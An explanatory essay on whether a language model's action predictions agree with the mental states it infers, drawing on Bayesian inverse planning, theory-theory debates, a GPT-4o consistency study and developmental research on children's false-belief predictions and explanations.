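# Consistency in theory of mind: testing whether a language model's predicted actions follow from the mental states it infers

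## Background: one model of the mind, used in two directions

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others, and to use those states to predict and explain behaviour. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them to others makes it possible to predict what they will do. Psychologists have since looked for theory of mind in infants, older children and other apes. More recently, researchers have looked for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment.

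People use theory of mind both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. Someone who knows that a friend is hungry and thinks the fridge is empty can predict that the friend will go out. Someone who sees the friend put on a coat at noon can infer the hunger and the belief about the fridge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), philosophers who think our everyday understanding of minds is a kind of theory usually assume that prediction and explanation are symmetrical, since both require a grasp of how a person's mental states relate to one another. If people use the same knowledge for both, their answers in the two directions should agree, even where they are wrong about people. Some researchers count this agreement, called consistency, among the defining features of theory of mind.

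### Beliefs, desires and costs

An action almost always follows from a combination of mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but enjoys singing in the rain, and so leaves the house without a raincoat or an umbrella. Someone who knew only about the belief would have predicted that Gene would take an umbrella. Knowing only a person's desire is not enough either. A person who wants coffee will walk to the kitchen if she thinks there is coffee there, and to the shop if she thinks her flatmate finished it yesterday. Philosophers call this everyday way of explaining actions belief-desire psychology.

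Beliefs and desires alone don't account for effort. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people, from infancy on, expect others to choose the plan with the highest utility, which is the reward of the goal minus the effort of reaching it. In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. Although the puppet chose each snack equally often, the children concluded that it preferred crackers, which it chose when distance made no difference.

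In another experiment, the experimenters asked children which of two puppets couldn't climb. Each puppet had taken cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. One puppet liked crackers better, and the other liked both the same. The children picked the one that liked crackers better, although neither had tried to climb. Only that puppet's choice needed explaining, because it had taken the food it liked less.

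The proposal describes what people assume about one another, which may be a poor account of how they actually decide. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compare it with intuitive physics, which oversimplifies the physical world but works well enough for everyday life. Whether someone's picture of other minds is accurate is therefore a separate question from whether they use the same picture to predict actions and to explain them.

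### The false-belief test

The best-known test of theory of mind turns on a belief that does not match the world. In the standard version, as Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, describe it, Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes away. While she is gone, Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks a child where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Four-year-olds tend to answer correctly that she will look in the basket, and younger children tend to get it wrong. (Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original version in 1983, with a puppet called Maxi whose mother moves the chocolate from one cupboard to another.)

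Sally's belief has to be false for the test to show much. If the chocolate had stayed in the basket, a child could answer correctly just by knowing where it was, without considering what Sally believed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others made this point in 1978, in comments on the chimpanzee paper. Premack and Woodruff had shown a chimpanzee called Sarah short videos of a man struggling to get some bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24. She may have understood what the man wanted, or she may have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it. Premack and Woodruff accepted that the experiment could not by itself show which explanation was right.

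A false-belief test rules out the simplest shortcut but not others. The rule "people look for things where they left them" gives the right answer about Sally without mentioning beliefs. Both this rule and a full understanding of minds yield the answer "basket", so the answer alone doesn't show which of them produced it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, make the same point with the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees itself in a mirror and touches a mark on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. The robot would pass, and we would learn nothing about whether it recognises itself. Hu and colleagues therefore separate two things people may mean when they credit a language model with theory of mind: that its answers match human answers,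 or that it arrives at them by the same kind of computation as humans.

The test still has some value for children. Bloom and German want psychologists to stop treating it as *the* test of theory of mind, but one of their main complaints is that failure is hard to interpret. The story is hard to follow, and three-year-olds also fail a similar task about an out-of-date photograph, which involves no false beliefs. They still regard success as informative, and think that a pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be an important finding. A pass by a language model is harder to interpret, because the text it learned from may well contain many retellings of the Sally story along with the answer. Asking several related questions gives a researcher more evidence, because a shortcut that works for one question may not give compatible answers to the others.

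### The forward model and its inverse

A forward model predicts a person's action from their beliefs, desires and situation. Mental-state inference works in the reverse direction, from an action and a situation to the beliefs or desires behind the action. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) treat theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states generate behaviour. An earlier version of their study, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), describes running this model forwards to predict an action and inverting it to infer a mental state.

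The inverse direction is harder. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where to go, she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand, or she may be erratic. Several mental states could produce the same movement, so an observer choosing among them needs a prior, which is the probability the observer gives to each mental state before seeing the action.

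A small example shows how the pieces combine. Mara leaves her office, walks past a cafe next door and goes to another one several streets away. Does she prefer the far cafe's cake? Suppose that an observer starts with a prior of 0.3 that she does. The observer also thinks that Mara would go to the far cafe with probability 0.8 if she prefers its cake, and with probability 0.1 if she does not (she might fancy the walk). These last two numbers are the observer's forward model. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, turns them around:

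P(prefers | goes far) = P(goes far | prefers) × P(prefers) / P(goes far)

The vertical bar means "given". The denominator is the total probability that Mara goes to the far cafe, whatever her reason, and equals the sum of the products in the table.

| Mara's preference | Prior | Probability that she goes far | Product | Inferred probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the far cafe's cake | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77 |
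| Does not | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 0.23 |

So the walk raises the probability from 0.3 to about 0.77. An observer with a prior of 0.05 would end at about 0.30 after seeing the same walk. The inference also depends on what Mara believes. If she thinks the near cafe is closed, she will probably go to the far one whatever her taste in cake, so the observer learns nothing about her taste from the walk. Both rows then hold 0.9 instead of 0.8 and 0.1, and the inferred probability stays at 0.3.

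The forward model's probabilities can be calculated from the utility of each action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum assume that people usually choose the best action but sometimes slip, and that slips become rarer as the gap in utility grows. For two options, a standard formula (the softmax) gives the probability of going to the far cafe as 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the utility of the far cafe minus that of the near one. Suppose the longer walk lowers utility by 2.2 and the cake adds 3.6 for someone who prefers it. Then d is 1.4 with the preference and −2.2 without it, so the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10.

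In most real cases the observer knows neither the beliefs nor the desires and has to infer both at once. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people an animation of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican truck might come. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it until the far spot comes into view, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers judged that the student wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly believed that the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot.

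Baker and colleagues contrast two accounts of how people reach such judgments. On the model-based account, viewers have a forward model and invert it. On the cue-based account, they have learned direct associations between movements and mental states, such as that people want what they reach for. That association doesn't easily explain how viewers infer a preference for the Mexican truck, which never appears in the scene. In simpler scenes, both accounts may give the same answer. Comparing the two directions is useful there because a system that relied on associations could have one set for predicting actions and another for inferring mental states, with nothing to keep the two consistent.

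For an observer with a single model, the prior of 0.3 and the predictions of 0.8 and 0.1 fix the inference at 0.77. If the observer answered 0.4 when asked directly how likely Mara is to prefer the far cafe's cake, its inference would be inconsistent with its predictions. An answer of 0.77 would be consistent even if Mara hates cake and went there to meet a friend.

The match matters because people may want to rely on a language model's social judgments in situations far from anything in its training data, and Muchovej and colleagues argue that a model with a theory of mind would be more trustworthy there. Premack and Woodruff made a similar distinction for animals and people. In their view, associations can produce expectations in highly familiar situations, but expectations in novel situations come from a theory.

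### Getting probabilities from a language model

To do the cafe arithmetic for a language model, a researcher needs probabilities from the model. One source is the probability it computes, at each step, for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The researcher can describe Mara's tastes and surroundings, ask which cafe she will go to, and read off the probabilities of "far" and "near" as the next token. If "far" has 0.72 and "near" has 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, dividing both by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.8 and 0.2. Muchovej and colleagues use next-token probabilities this way with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, treating the probabilities of two possible answers as the model's distribution over what a character will do.

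This takes only one query per scenario, but it requires access to the probabilities, which not every company provides. It also works less well for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, as many recent ones do. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model reaches the word "far", so the probability of that token tends to be near 0 or 1. That probability reflects only one of the many chains of reasoning the model could have written.

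Repeated sampling avoids both difficulties. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, using settings that let its answers vary, and counts how often each answer appears. If 80 answers out of 100 name the far cafe, the estimate is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.04. Halving that error takes four times as many queries. Rare answers are a particular problem because an answer with a true probability of 0.01 will be missing from more than a third of batches of 100. Suppose that, when Mara lacks the preference, a model names the far cafe with probability 0.01 instead of the 0.1 in the table. A batch with no such answers would put the estimate at 0, and Bayes' rule would then make the preference certain if Mara went to the far cafe.

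The easiest method is to ask the model how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that Mara prefers the far cafe's cake. This works with any model and resembles what psychologists do with people (the viewers of the food-truck animation gave ratings on a seven-point scale). But the number is also text that the model generates. A model could write "80" and still, over many samples, name the far cafe much more or less often than 80% of the time.

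The methods may not agree, so a researcher who takes action predictions from token probabilities and inferences from stated percentages would be comparing methods as well as directions. The researcher also needs a prior, which has to come from the model or from an assumption. If the researcher assumes that Mara's two possible preferences are equally likely, the predictions of 0.8 and 0.1 give an inference of about 0.89. A model that started from a prior of 0.3 and answered 0.77 would then look inconsistent, even though it had followed its own forward model exactly.

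## What consistency requires, and whether it defines theory of mind

### The argument from the word "theory"

Muchovej and colleagues take the word "theory" in "theory of mind" literally, to mean a unified set of principles for both predicting and explaining something. In a theory of mind, these principles make up a causal model, and Muchovej and colleagues conclude that it must be coherent, abstract and consistent. An observer's theory is coherent if the observer uses beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions. It is abstract if the observer uses the same causal model in situations that look different but share a logical structure. For example, someone who expects Mara to walk further for better cake should also expect her to queue longer for it. The theory is consistent if the observer's inferences about mental states are the ones that its own action predictions support.

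The idea that children's understanding of minds is a theory comes from developmental psychology, where it is called "theory-theory". Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended it in 1992, and Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff developed it at length in *Words, Thoughts, and Theories* (1997). They hold that children learn about the world much as scientists do, by forming theories and revising them when the evidence goes against them. Muchovej and colleagues cite the book for their definition of a theory.

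However, the book does not list consistency among the features that make something a theory. Stich and Nichols (1998), in *Theory Theory To The Max*, a critical review of the book, count ten features. The list includes abstractness and coherence, but with other meanings. For Gopnik and Meltzoff, a theory is abstract if its terms differ from those that describe the evidence (Mara's preference, unlike her walk, cannot be seen). It is coherent if laws connect the things it posits. Another feature is causality, meaning that the theory posits hidden causes behind the evidence. Most of the rest concern how theories change and what people use them for, including prediction and explanation. Consistency follows from these features only if people predict and explain with the same causal claims. That is an additional assumption, though a plausible one, since people have theories largely to use them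 for both.

Gopnik (1996) writes in *The Scientist as Child* that she is looking for a natural kind (a grouping that exists in nature, such as a species), not for necessary and sufficient conditions. She expects some scientific theories to lack some of the features she describes. A theory of mind without consistency might then still be a theory of mind, just as a bird that can't fly is still a bird.

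Gopnik and Meltzoff describe a case in which they think babies hold a theory and contradict it. At about 9 to 12 months, babies who have several times seen a toy go under one cloth and come out again keep searching under that cloth after seeing the toy go under a second one. Gopnik and Meltzoff think that these babies have a theory that a hidden object stays where it disappeared, and also a rule of thumb that things turn up where they turned up before. The theory and the rule give incompatible predictions, and Gopnik and Meltzoff suspect that this conflict is the main reason babies later drop the rule. Stich and Nichols find this explanation strained, partly because babies sometimes make the mistake while the toy is in plain view. But if Gopnik and Meltzoff are right, babies can hold a theory for months while also following a rule that contradicts it.

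"Theory" also has looser senses. Stich and Nichols themselves used the word for almost any collection of beliefs. Leslie (2000), a critic of theory-theory, distinguishes the modest claim that people acquire abstract knowledge and opinions about things like minds and ghosts from the claim that a child's theory of mind really is a theory. Someone with a theory in the loose sense could have one set of beliefs about what people will do and another about why they did it, with nothing to keep the two consistent. Muchovej and colleagues' argument therefore depends on the stronger sense, in which one causal model both predicts and explains actions.

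There is some evidence that young children's concepts of mental states are connected in the way the stronger sense requires. In the first experiment of *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind* (1996), three-year-olds who had failed a false-belief test practised for two weeks with feedback. One group practised on beliefs, the other on desires and perception, and both groups did better on false beliefs afterwards. If each concept had separate rules, practice with desires and perception should not have helped with beliefs. This falls short of showing consistency, because a child could connect desires with beliefs when predicting actions but reason differently when explaining them.

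### Strict and lenient consistency

Consistency can be a precise numerical requirement or a looser one. For the precise version, write F(a | m) for the probability that an observer gives to action a by someone in mental state m. F is the observer's forward model for the situation in question. Write P(m) for the observer's prior, and I(m | a) for the observer's answer when someone asks directly how likely m is, given a. The observer is strictly consistent if, for every action and every mental state,

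I(m | a) = F(a | m) × P(m) / [the sum of F(a | n) × P(n) over every mental state n]

The right-hand side is the Bayesian inversion of the forward model, and it comes to 0.77 for Mara's walk to the far cafe. Muchovej and colleagues' stricter test, the Bayesian check, compares the two sides of this equation.

Often the observer already knows part of the person's mind, for instance that Mara believes both cafes are open. The forward model must then predict what people with that belief would do, and the prior must be the probability that such people have the preference. A belief about opening hours makes little difference to how likely someone is to prefer a certain cake, unless the observer thinks that people tend to believe what they would like to be true.

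Lenient consistency requires only that the forward model predict an action when given the mental state that the observer offered to explain it. Muchovej and colleagues introduce this validity check because a system might have a causal model without reasoning by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the observer predicts, as before, that Mara will go to the far cafe with probability 0.8 if she prefers its cake and 0.1 if she does not. Whether the observer puts the probability that she prefers it at 0.55, 0.77 or 0.99, its answer passes the validity check, because the preference is the more likely state and predicts the walk. Only 0.77 passes the Bayesian check. The explanation "she thinks the near cafe is closed" would also pass the validity check, because someone who thought so would probably go to the far one. Passing the validity check shows that an explanation would account for the action, but not that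 the observer has weighed it properly against the alternatives.

Strict consistency is therefore the stronger requirement, with one exception. An observer who initially gave only a 0.05 probability to Mara preferring the cake would raise it to about 0.30 after seeing the walk. Its best explanation would still be that she does *not* prefer the cake, with probability 0.70. This explanation fails the validity check, because someone without the preference would go to the near cafe nine times out of ten. But the observer followed Bayes' rule exactly, and it thinks the preference is so rare that Mara more probably just felt like walking.

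This can't happen if the priors are equal and at least one mental state predicts the action, because the most probable state is then the one that makes the action most likely. It also can't happen if each mental state completely determines the action, because Bayes' rule then gives probability 0 to every state that leads to a different action. Muchovej and colleagues call the validity check "a requirement of any causal model". That is true of models in which mental states determine actions, but some good probabilistic models will fail the check.

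### Consistent and wrong

Neither form of consistency requires the observer to be right about people. Suppose an observer reverses the two predictions, and thinks that Mara would go to the far cafe with probability 0.1 if she prefers its cake and 0.8 if she does not. With the same prior of 0.3, this observer should conclude from her walk that she prefers the cake with probability 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05. The observer's predictions are odd, but this conclusion is consistent with them. The table shows what happens when observers with either set of predictions give either answer.

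| Predicted probability of going far, with and without the preference | Inferred probability of the preference | Strictly consistent? | Sensible about people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.77 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.05 | No | Only the predictions |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.77 | No | Only the inference |

An ordinary test of mental-state inference would miss only the last row. The observer there gives the answer most people would give, so a researcher who asked only about mental states would mark it correct.

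Muchovej and colleagues give a similar example. Someone at a film festival passes up a film that starts in five minutes and waits 90 minutes for one she believes is a romance. An observer infers that she likes action films. The inference is consistent if the same observer would predict that an action fan with that belief would choose the later film.

They want to allow for such cases because theories of mind vary. Children's differ from adults', other primates' differ from ours, and they vary somewhat between cultures, so a language model might have its own theory that a comparison with human answers would miss. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, also want a framework that can describe different theories of mind, and they use theirs to sketch one for a three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs. A child with this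 theory would wrongly predict that Sally will look for her chocolate in the box, because that is where it is. If Sally went to the basket instead, the child would have to conclude that she wanted something other than the chocolate, which is also wrong but consistent with the prediction.

Researchers can test for consistency without first deciding what the right answers are, which is a practical advantage. But a good result doesn't show whether the observer is useful. For example, anyone who relied on the observer with the reversed predictions to choose Mara's birthday cake would always choose badly.

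### Inconsistent answers from a single model

Muchovej and colleagues expect a system with a single causal model to score at or near the maximum on both checks. But a system can have such a model and still give answers that don't fit it, just as people who know their times tables can make mistakes in long division.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. Suppose an observer cannot calculate with probabilities but can imagine cases. It imagines five people who walked to the far cafe, drawing them at random in the proportions its forward model and prior imply, and counts how many prefer the cake. The exact answer is 0.77, but a count out of five can only give multiples of 0.2. About 92% of the time, the observer will answer 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

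Inference also takes more work than prediction. To predict what Mara will do, given her beliefs and desires, the observer needs to consider only that one combination of beliefs and desires. To infer them from what she did, it has to consider every combination she might have. Ten possible beliefs and ten possible desires make 100 combinations. An observer that considers only the few that come to mind will give those few too much probability.

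Or the observer may take a shortcut, such as ignoring the prior. It would then answer 0.89, which is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), and would pass the validity check but fail the Bayesian check.

Chandra and colleagues' account suggests a less obvious way for answers to be inconsistent. They distinguish a theory of mind from the models that people build with it. The theory is like a small programming language, with words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses", and thinking about a particular situation is like writing a program in that language. They illustrate this with a real language called memo. One of their programs describes Zoe, who wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he will go to. It predicts where she will look for him and, if they meet, what she will conclude about where he works. Memo's rules prevent some mistakes. For example, it rejects a program in which Zoe simply goes to whichever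 bar Ali is in, because she doesn't know where he is.

Using the same program for prediction and inference gives consistent answers, but an observer could write one program to predict Mara's choice and another to explain it. In the earlier calculation, the longer walk lowered utility by 2.2 and the cake added 3.6 for someone who prefers it. If the second program leaves out the walk, the probability that Mara goes far is 0.97 if she prefers the cake and 0.5 if she does not. After seeing her go far, the observer then infers a probability of 0.45 that she prefers the cake, instead of 0.77. The observer has used the same theory of mind throughout, and both programs are legitimate, but they describe different situations.

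These cases show that strict consistency is too much to demand of an observer with a single model. It is more reasonable to expect the observer's inferences to depend on its forward model, so that changing one changes the other. Suppose the observer learns that Mara loves long walks, and now thinks she would go to the far cafe with probability 0.7 even without the preference. The correct probability that she has the preference falls from 0.77 to 0.33. An observer that ignores the prior moves from 0.89 to 0.53, which is still too high but is a change in the right direction, because the observer is using its forward model. If its inferences came from a separate set of associations, the new predictions might not affect them at all.

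### Consistent answers without a model of minds

A system's predictions can also agree with its inferences without a causal model. In the simplest case, the system has memorised a table that lists the predictions 0.8 and 0.1 next to the inference 0.77. Someone needed a model, or at least a calculator, to write the table, but the system can look up the answers without either. Such a table is realistic only for a small number of situations. If situations differ in ten yes-or-no respects, a complete table needs 1,024 entries for each question, and with thirty it needs more than a billion. Agreement across many unfamiliar situations is therefore much better evidence of a causal model than agreement about Mara.

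An observer can also be consistent by ignoring minds. Suppose it predicts that Mara will go to the far cafe with probability 0.5 whether or not she prefers its cake. By Bayes' rule, her walk there is no evidence of her preference, so the inferred probability should stay at 0.3. An observer that leaves the probability unchanged in every case of this kind is strictly consistent, even though it treats desires as having no effect on what people do. It lacks coherence, which is one reason to test for coherence as well.

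The hardest case is an observer that knows which mental states go with which actions but doesn't know that the states cause the actions. Bayes' rule applies to correlations as well as causes. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (Tiehen, 2026) gives an example from Murcia, Spain. Church records from 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71% more likely on days when the church had held prayers for it within the past month. The economists who studied the records don't think the prayers worked. Droughts made people pray, and long dry spells in that region also tended to end in rain. Someone who had only the records could calculate how likely rain was after prayer and how likely it was that prayers had preceded a rainy day. The two answers would fit Bayes' rule, but this person still might not know whether praying brings rain.

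The same can happen with minds. People who carry umbrellas usually expect rain, so an observer who sees Mara with an umbrella can infer that she expects it. If a colleague pushed the umbrella into her hands, the inference no longer holds, because her beliefs didn't cause her to carry it. An observer who knew only the correlation would make the same inference in both cases. To distinguish this observer from one with a causal model, a researcher has to ask what would happen if someone intervened, and neither the Bayesian check nor the validity check does this by itself.

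Tiehen thinks that language models are like the person with the church records. He argues that they have learned how words such as "belief" and "pain" occur together with other words, and that they answer questions about minds on that basis, without a theory of what beliefs and pains cause. He builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that no system can learn causes from correlations alone, because the same correlations are compatible with different causes. He mostly assumes that this applies to language models, and notes that some researchers are more optimistic. One reason for optimism is that, unlike the church records, the text these models learn from is full of people's statements about what causes what, including reports of experiments. Even a perfect score for consistency would not refute Tiehen, because he could reply that the model had learned a consistent set of correlations.

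So consistency is not sufficient for theory of mind, and in its strict form it is not necessary either. If it were, an observer that neglected a prior would lack theory of mind, and so might many people. Consistency is better treated as evidence, which is stronger when the same result would be hard to produce in another way. Agreement across thousands of new situations in which beliefs and desires favor different actions would be hard to get from separate sets of associations for inference and prediction. A severe failure is also informative. If an observer uses a single model for both tasks, noise and shortcuts should still leave some relationship between its inferences and its predictions, so unrelated answers would be hard to explain with a single model. GPT-4o fell short on both of Muchovej and colleagues' checks, but how much this counts against it depends on the size and pattern of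 the shortfall.

### Other definitions of theory of mind

How much consistency matters also depends on the definition of theory of mind. Hu and colleagues distinguish two senses, the weaker of which is giving the same answers as people. In that sense, consistency matters only as far as people are consistent. Where people's predictions conflict with their inferences, a model that matches people perfectly will have the same inconsistencies.

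If theory of mind means using the same computation as people, a model that has it will be consistent only if the human computation is. Hu and colleagues also describe a stronger claim about what that computation is, namely that people have something like a theory of how mental states lead to actions and invert it to infer mental states from actions. If so, we would expect consistency, apart from noise and shortcuts.

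Muchovej and colleagues' definition differs from all three that Hu and colleagues describe. They keep the theory and the inversion but don't require either to resemble the human version. A system with a consistent but thoroughly nonhuman psychology would have a theory of mind under their definition but not under the other three.

Simulation theory, the main rival to theory-theory as an account of people, holds that we understand others by running some of our own mental machinery "off-line". To predict Mara's choice, we imagine wanting that cake and standing at that office door, and see what we would decide. We can't run a decision backwards, but we can explain her walk by trying out different desires until one leads to the far cafe. An explanation found this way automatically passes the validity check. Someone who simulates could therefore be consistent without having a theory, and their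 mistakes in prediction would match their mistakes in explanation. For example, a keen walker who imagines being Mara will overestimate how often people go to the far cafe without caring about the cake, and so will treat her walk as weaker evidence that she wants the cake. Tiehen sets simulation aside and assumes theory-theory, but a researcher can test for consistency without choosing between them.

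Consistency also does not show how an observer acquired its model. Some psychologists think we understand minds through an innate module, a specialised mental system shaped by evolution that new evidence cannot revise. Stich and Nichols point out that a module could share every feature of a theory except those that concern change. Gopnik and Meltzoff consider those features the most important, so they would deny that the module was a theory, however consistent its answers were.

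Interpretationists would object to the search for a hidden model. On their view, which Daniel Dennett defended, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as rational and attributing those beliefs and desires to it. A system would then have a theory of mind if it behaved as something with beliefs about other minds would. Suppose an observer predicts 0.8 and 0.1 and starts from a prior of 0.3. If it infers 0.77, we can easily describe it as thinking that people will usually walk further for cake they prefer. If it infers 0.4 instead, no single belief about people and cake accounts for all of its answers, and we would have to say that it changes its mind depending on the question. For interpretationists, consistency is therefore part of what makes it correct to attribute a theory of mind, and since consistency comes in degrees, so does having a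 theory of mind. A memorised table would be no worse than a causal model if it kept giving suitable answers in new situations.

A system might have several theories of mind. Muchovej and colleagues suggest that a language model could have learned narrow causal models for different kinds of situation, perhaps one for people walking to cafes and another for people choosing films. Each causal model could be consistent, but the language model as a whole would lack abstractness. The researchers test for consistency partly to see whether GPT-4o has theories of this kind.

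Other researchers also divide knowledge into domains, but less finely. Gopnik and Meltzoff describe separate theories for objects, actions and kinds of things. In *Science and Core Knowledge*, a reply to Gopnik, Carey and Spelke (1996) argue that babies start with several distinct systems of knowledge that resemble theories only in some respects. Chandra and colleagues propose one language for minds and others for domains such as physics. They want the language for minds to cover any social situation that people can think about, with any number of people, who may be thinking about one another's thoughts. If a system's theories are much narrower than that, it is hard to say what makes them theories. A theory that covered only Mara and her two cafes would consist of a few numbers that could just as well be stored in a table.

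## Whether people's own predictions and inferences agree

If consistency is part of having a theory of mind, people's predictions and inferences should agree. To test this directly, researchers would ask the same people, in the same situations, to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions, and compare their answers. The best-known studies do only part of this.

### Working out what someone saw

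After their experiment with the hungry student, Baker and colleagues ran a second one, in which 176 people watched the path a customer walked and inferred which of three food carts stood to the north, which to the west and which to the east. Participants could not see the carts, which sell Afghani, Burmese and Colombian food. They were told that the customer likes Afghani food best and Colombian food least, and that he keeps searching until he finds the best cart that is open. The Colombian cart is always open, but the other two may be closed.

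On one path, the customer can see the north cart from where he starts. He walks a few steps until he can also see the west cart, then turns back and eats at the north one. The north cart must be Burmese. If it were Afghani, he would have gone straight to it. If it were Colombian, he would have settled for it only after finding both others closed, and he never looked in the east. The Afghani cart must be in the west and closed, because otherwise he would have kept looking for it. That puts the Colombian cart in the east, and participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement from the six possible ones.

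Baker and colleagues' model reaches the same answer by planning. For each of 24 possible worlds (six arrangements, with the Afghani and Burmese carts each open or closed), it calculates how a nearly rational customer would search and how probable the observed path is. It then applies Bayes' rule with equal priors. The table shows how closely the predictions of this model and three simpler ones correlate with people's average ratings (1 is a perfect fit). It also covers the first experiment, in which 16 people judged the student's desires and beliefs in 73 scenes.

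| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planning model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Beliefs are always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row supports the naive utility calculus, the proposal that people expect others to weigh rewards against effort. People evidently consider the effort of walking when they infer what the student expected to find behind the building. If walking took no effort, he might look there for no particular reason, and his detour would be poor evidence of what he expected.

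The last row gives the planning account less support, because a formula that only tracks which way the student moves fits people's judgments of his beliefs as well as the planning model does. But Baker and colleagues had to fit ten weights to people's answers to get that match. For the carts, they needed 48 new weights and still got a much poorer fit. The planning model needs little adjustment between the two tasks.

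However, participants in both experiments only made inferences. They were not asked to predict where the customer would go next, or what a student who wanted Mexican food would do. Children in the two puppet experiments described earlier also made only inferences, about what a puppet liked or whether it could climb. In Baker and colleagues' study, the researchers supplied the forward model themselves and chose how often its agent slips so as to match people's inferences.

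A good fit of this kind can't show what people would predict, because many forward models lead to the same inference. The observer who predicted Mara's walk with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 inferred a preference with probability 0.77. An observer whose predictions are 0.4 and 0.05 also infers 0.77, because under Bayes' rule the predictions affect the inference only through their ratio. Yet the two observers disagree about whether someone who loves the far cafe's cake will usually make the walk. Researchers have to ask people for their predictions to find out which observer they resemble.

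### Children who predict and children who explain

Developmental psychologists have asked children for both predictions and explanations to learn which ability comes first. Children can show that they understand false beliefs by predicting where Sally will look for her chocolate, or by explaining why she looked in the wrong place. If they use one theory for both, the two abilities should appear at about the same time, unless one task is harder for other reasons.

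In an influential 1989 experiment by Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman, 66% of three-year-olds explained a mistaken action correctly but only 31% predicted one, which suggested that people's predictions and inferences do not agree. Putko and Złotogórska (2014) review this experiment and later studies in *Predictions of Actions and Their Justifications in False-Belief Tasks*. The later studies variously found that explaining an action was easier than predicting it, harder, or about the same. Heinz Wimmer and Heinz Mayringer reported in 1998 that explanations do not develop before predictions. Bartsch (1998) questioned their evidence in *False Belief Prediction and Explanation*, and Wimmer and Mayringer (1998) defended it in a reply with the same title.

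Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. *Theory of Mind and Self-Control* (Perner, Lang and Kloo, 2002) describes Bartsch and Wellman's task, in which a puppet, Bill, has a cut and looks in an empty plaster box. Many children explained this only when prompted with "what does Bill think?", to which they answered "Band-Aids". They may have meant that Bill wanted one. In another study, the box held rocks, and many younger children kept giving the same answer about what the character thought even after the character had found the rocks.

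Elizabeth Robinson and Peter Mitchell tried to avoid this problem with a story about identical twins. The twins put their ball in a box. One leaves, and the other plays with the ball and puts it in a second box. When they come back, one twin goes to the first box, and the child has to say whether this is the twin who left or the one who stayed. In one of their experiments, 67% of children chose the right explanation, but only 15% made the right prediction in a comparable story.

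Perner and colleagues think that guessing produced most of this gap. A child who doesn't understand false beliefs will usually predict, wrongly, that people will look where the object really is, but has a 50% chance of guessing the right one of two explanations. They estimate that 24.5% of the children truly understood the explanation. But their calculation assumes that 85% guessed, and the two figures can't both be right. If everyone who didn't understand was guessing, a score of 67% implies that 34% understood. Guessing then accounts for more than half of the gap, but a sizable difference remains.

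Their own data are more informative because the same children did both tasks. In their first experiment, 56 children aged three to six heard two stories that asked for a prediction and three twin stories that asked for an explanation. Of the 17 children who got both predictions wrong, eight chose more right explanations than wrong ones and six chose more wrong than right, about what guessing would produce. Of the 27 who got both predictions right, all but one chose at least two right explanations. So when children only had to choose an explanation, those who could predict could also explain, and the others mostly could not.

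Predictions and explanations matched much less closely when children had to explain in their own words. In the second experiment, 73 children heard two prediction stories and two stories that ended with an open "why" question. The table shows how many children got each combination of scores.

| | No correct explanations | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct predictions | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| One correct prediction | 10 | 2 | 1 |
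| Two correct predictions | 15 | 10 | 13 |

Fifteen children predicted perfectly and explained nothing correctly, and only two did the opposite. The correlation between prediction and explanation scores was 0.38, and it fell to 0.08 after the researchers controlled for age, vocabulary and memory for the story. The corresponding drops in the first experiment were from 0.58 to 0.22 for open explanations and from 0.62 to 0.37 for forced choices. Much of the raw correlation therefore arises because older and more verbal children do better on both tasks.

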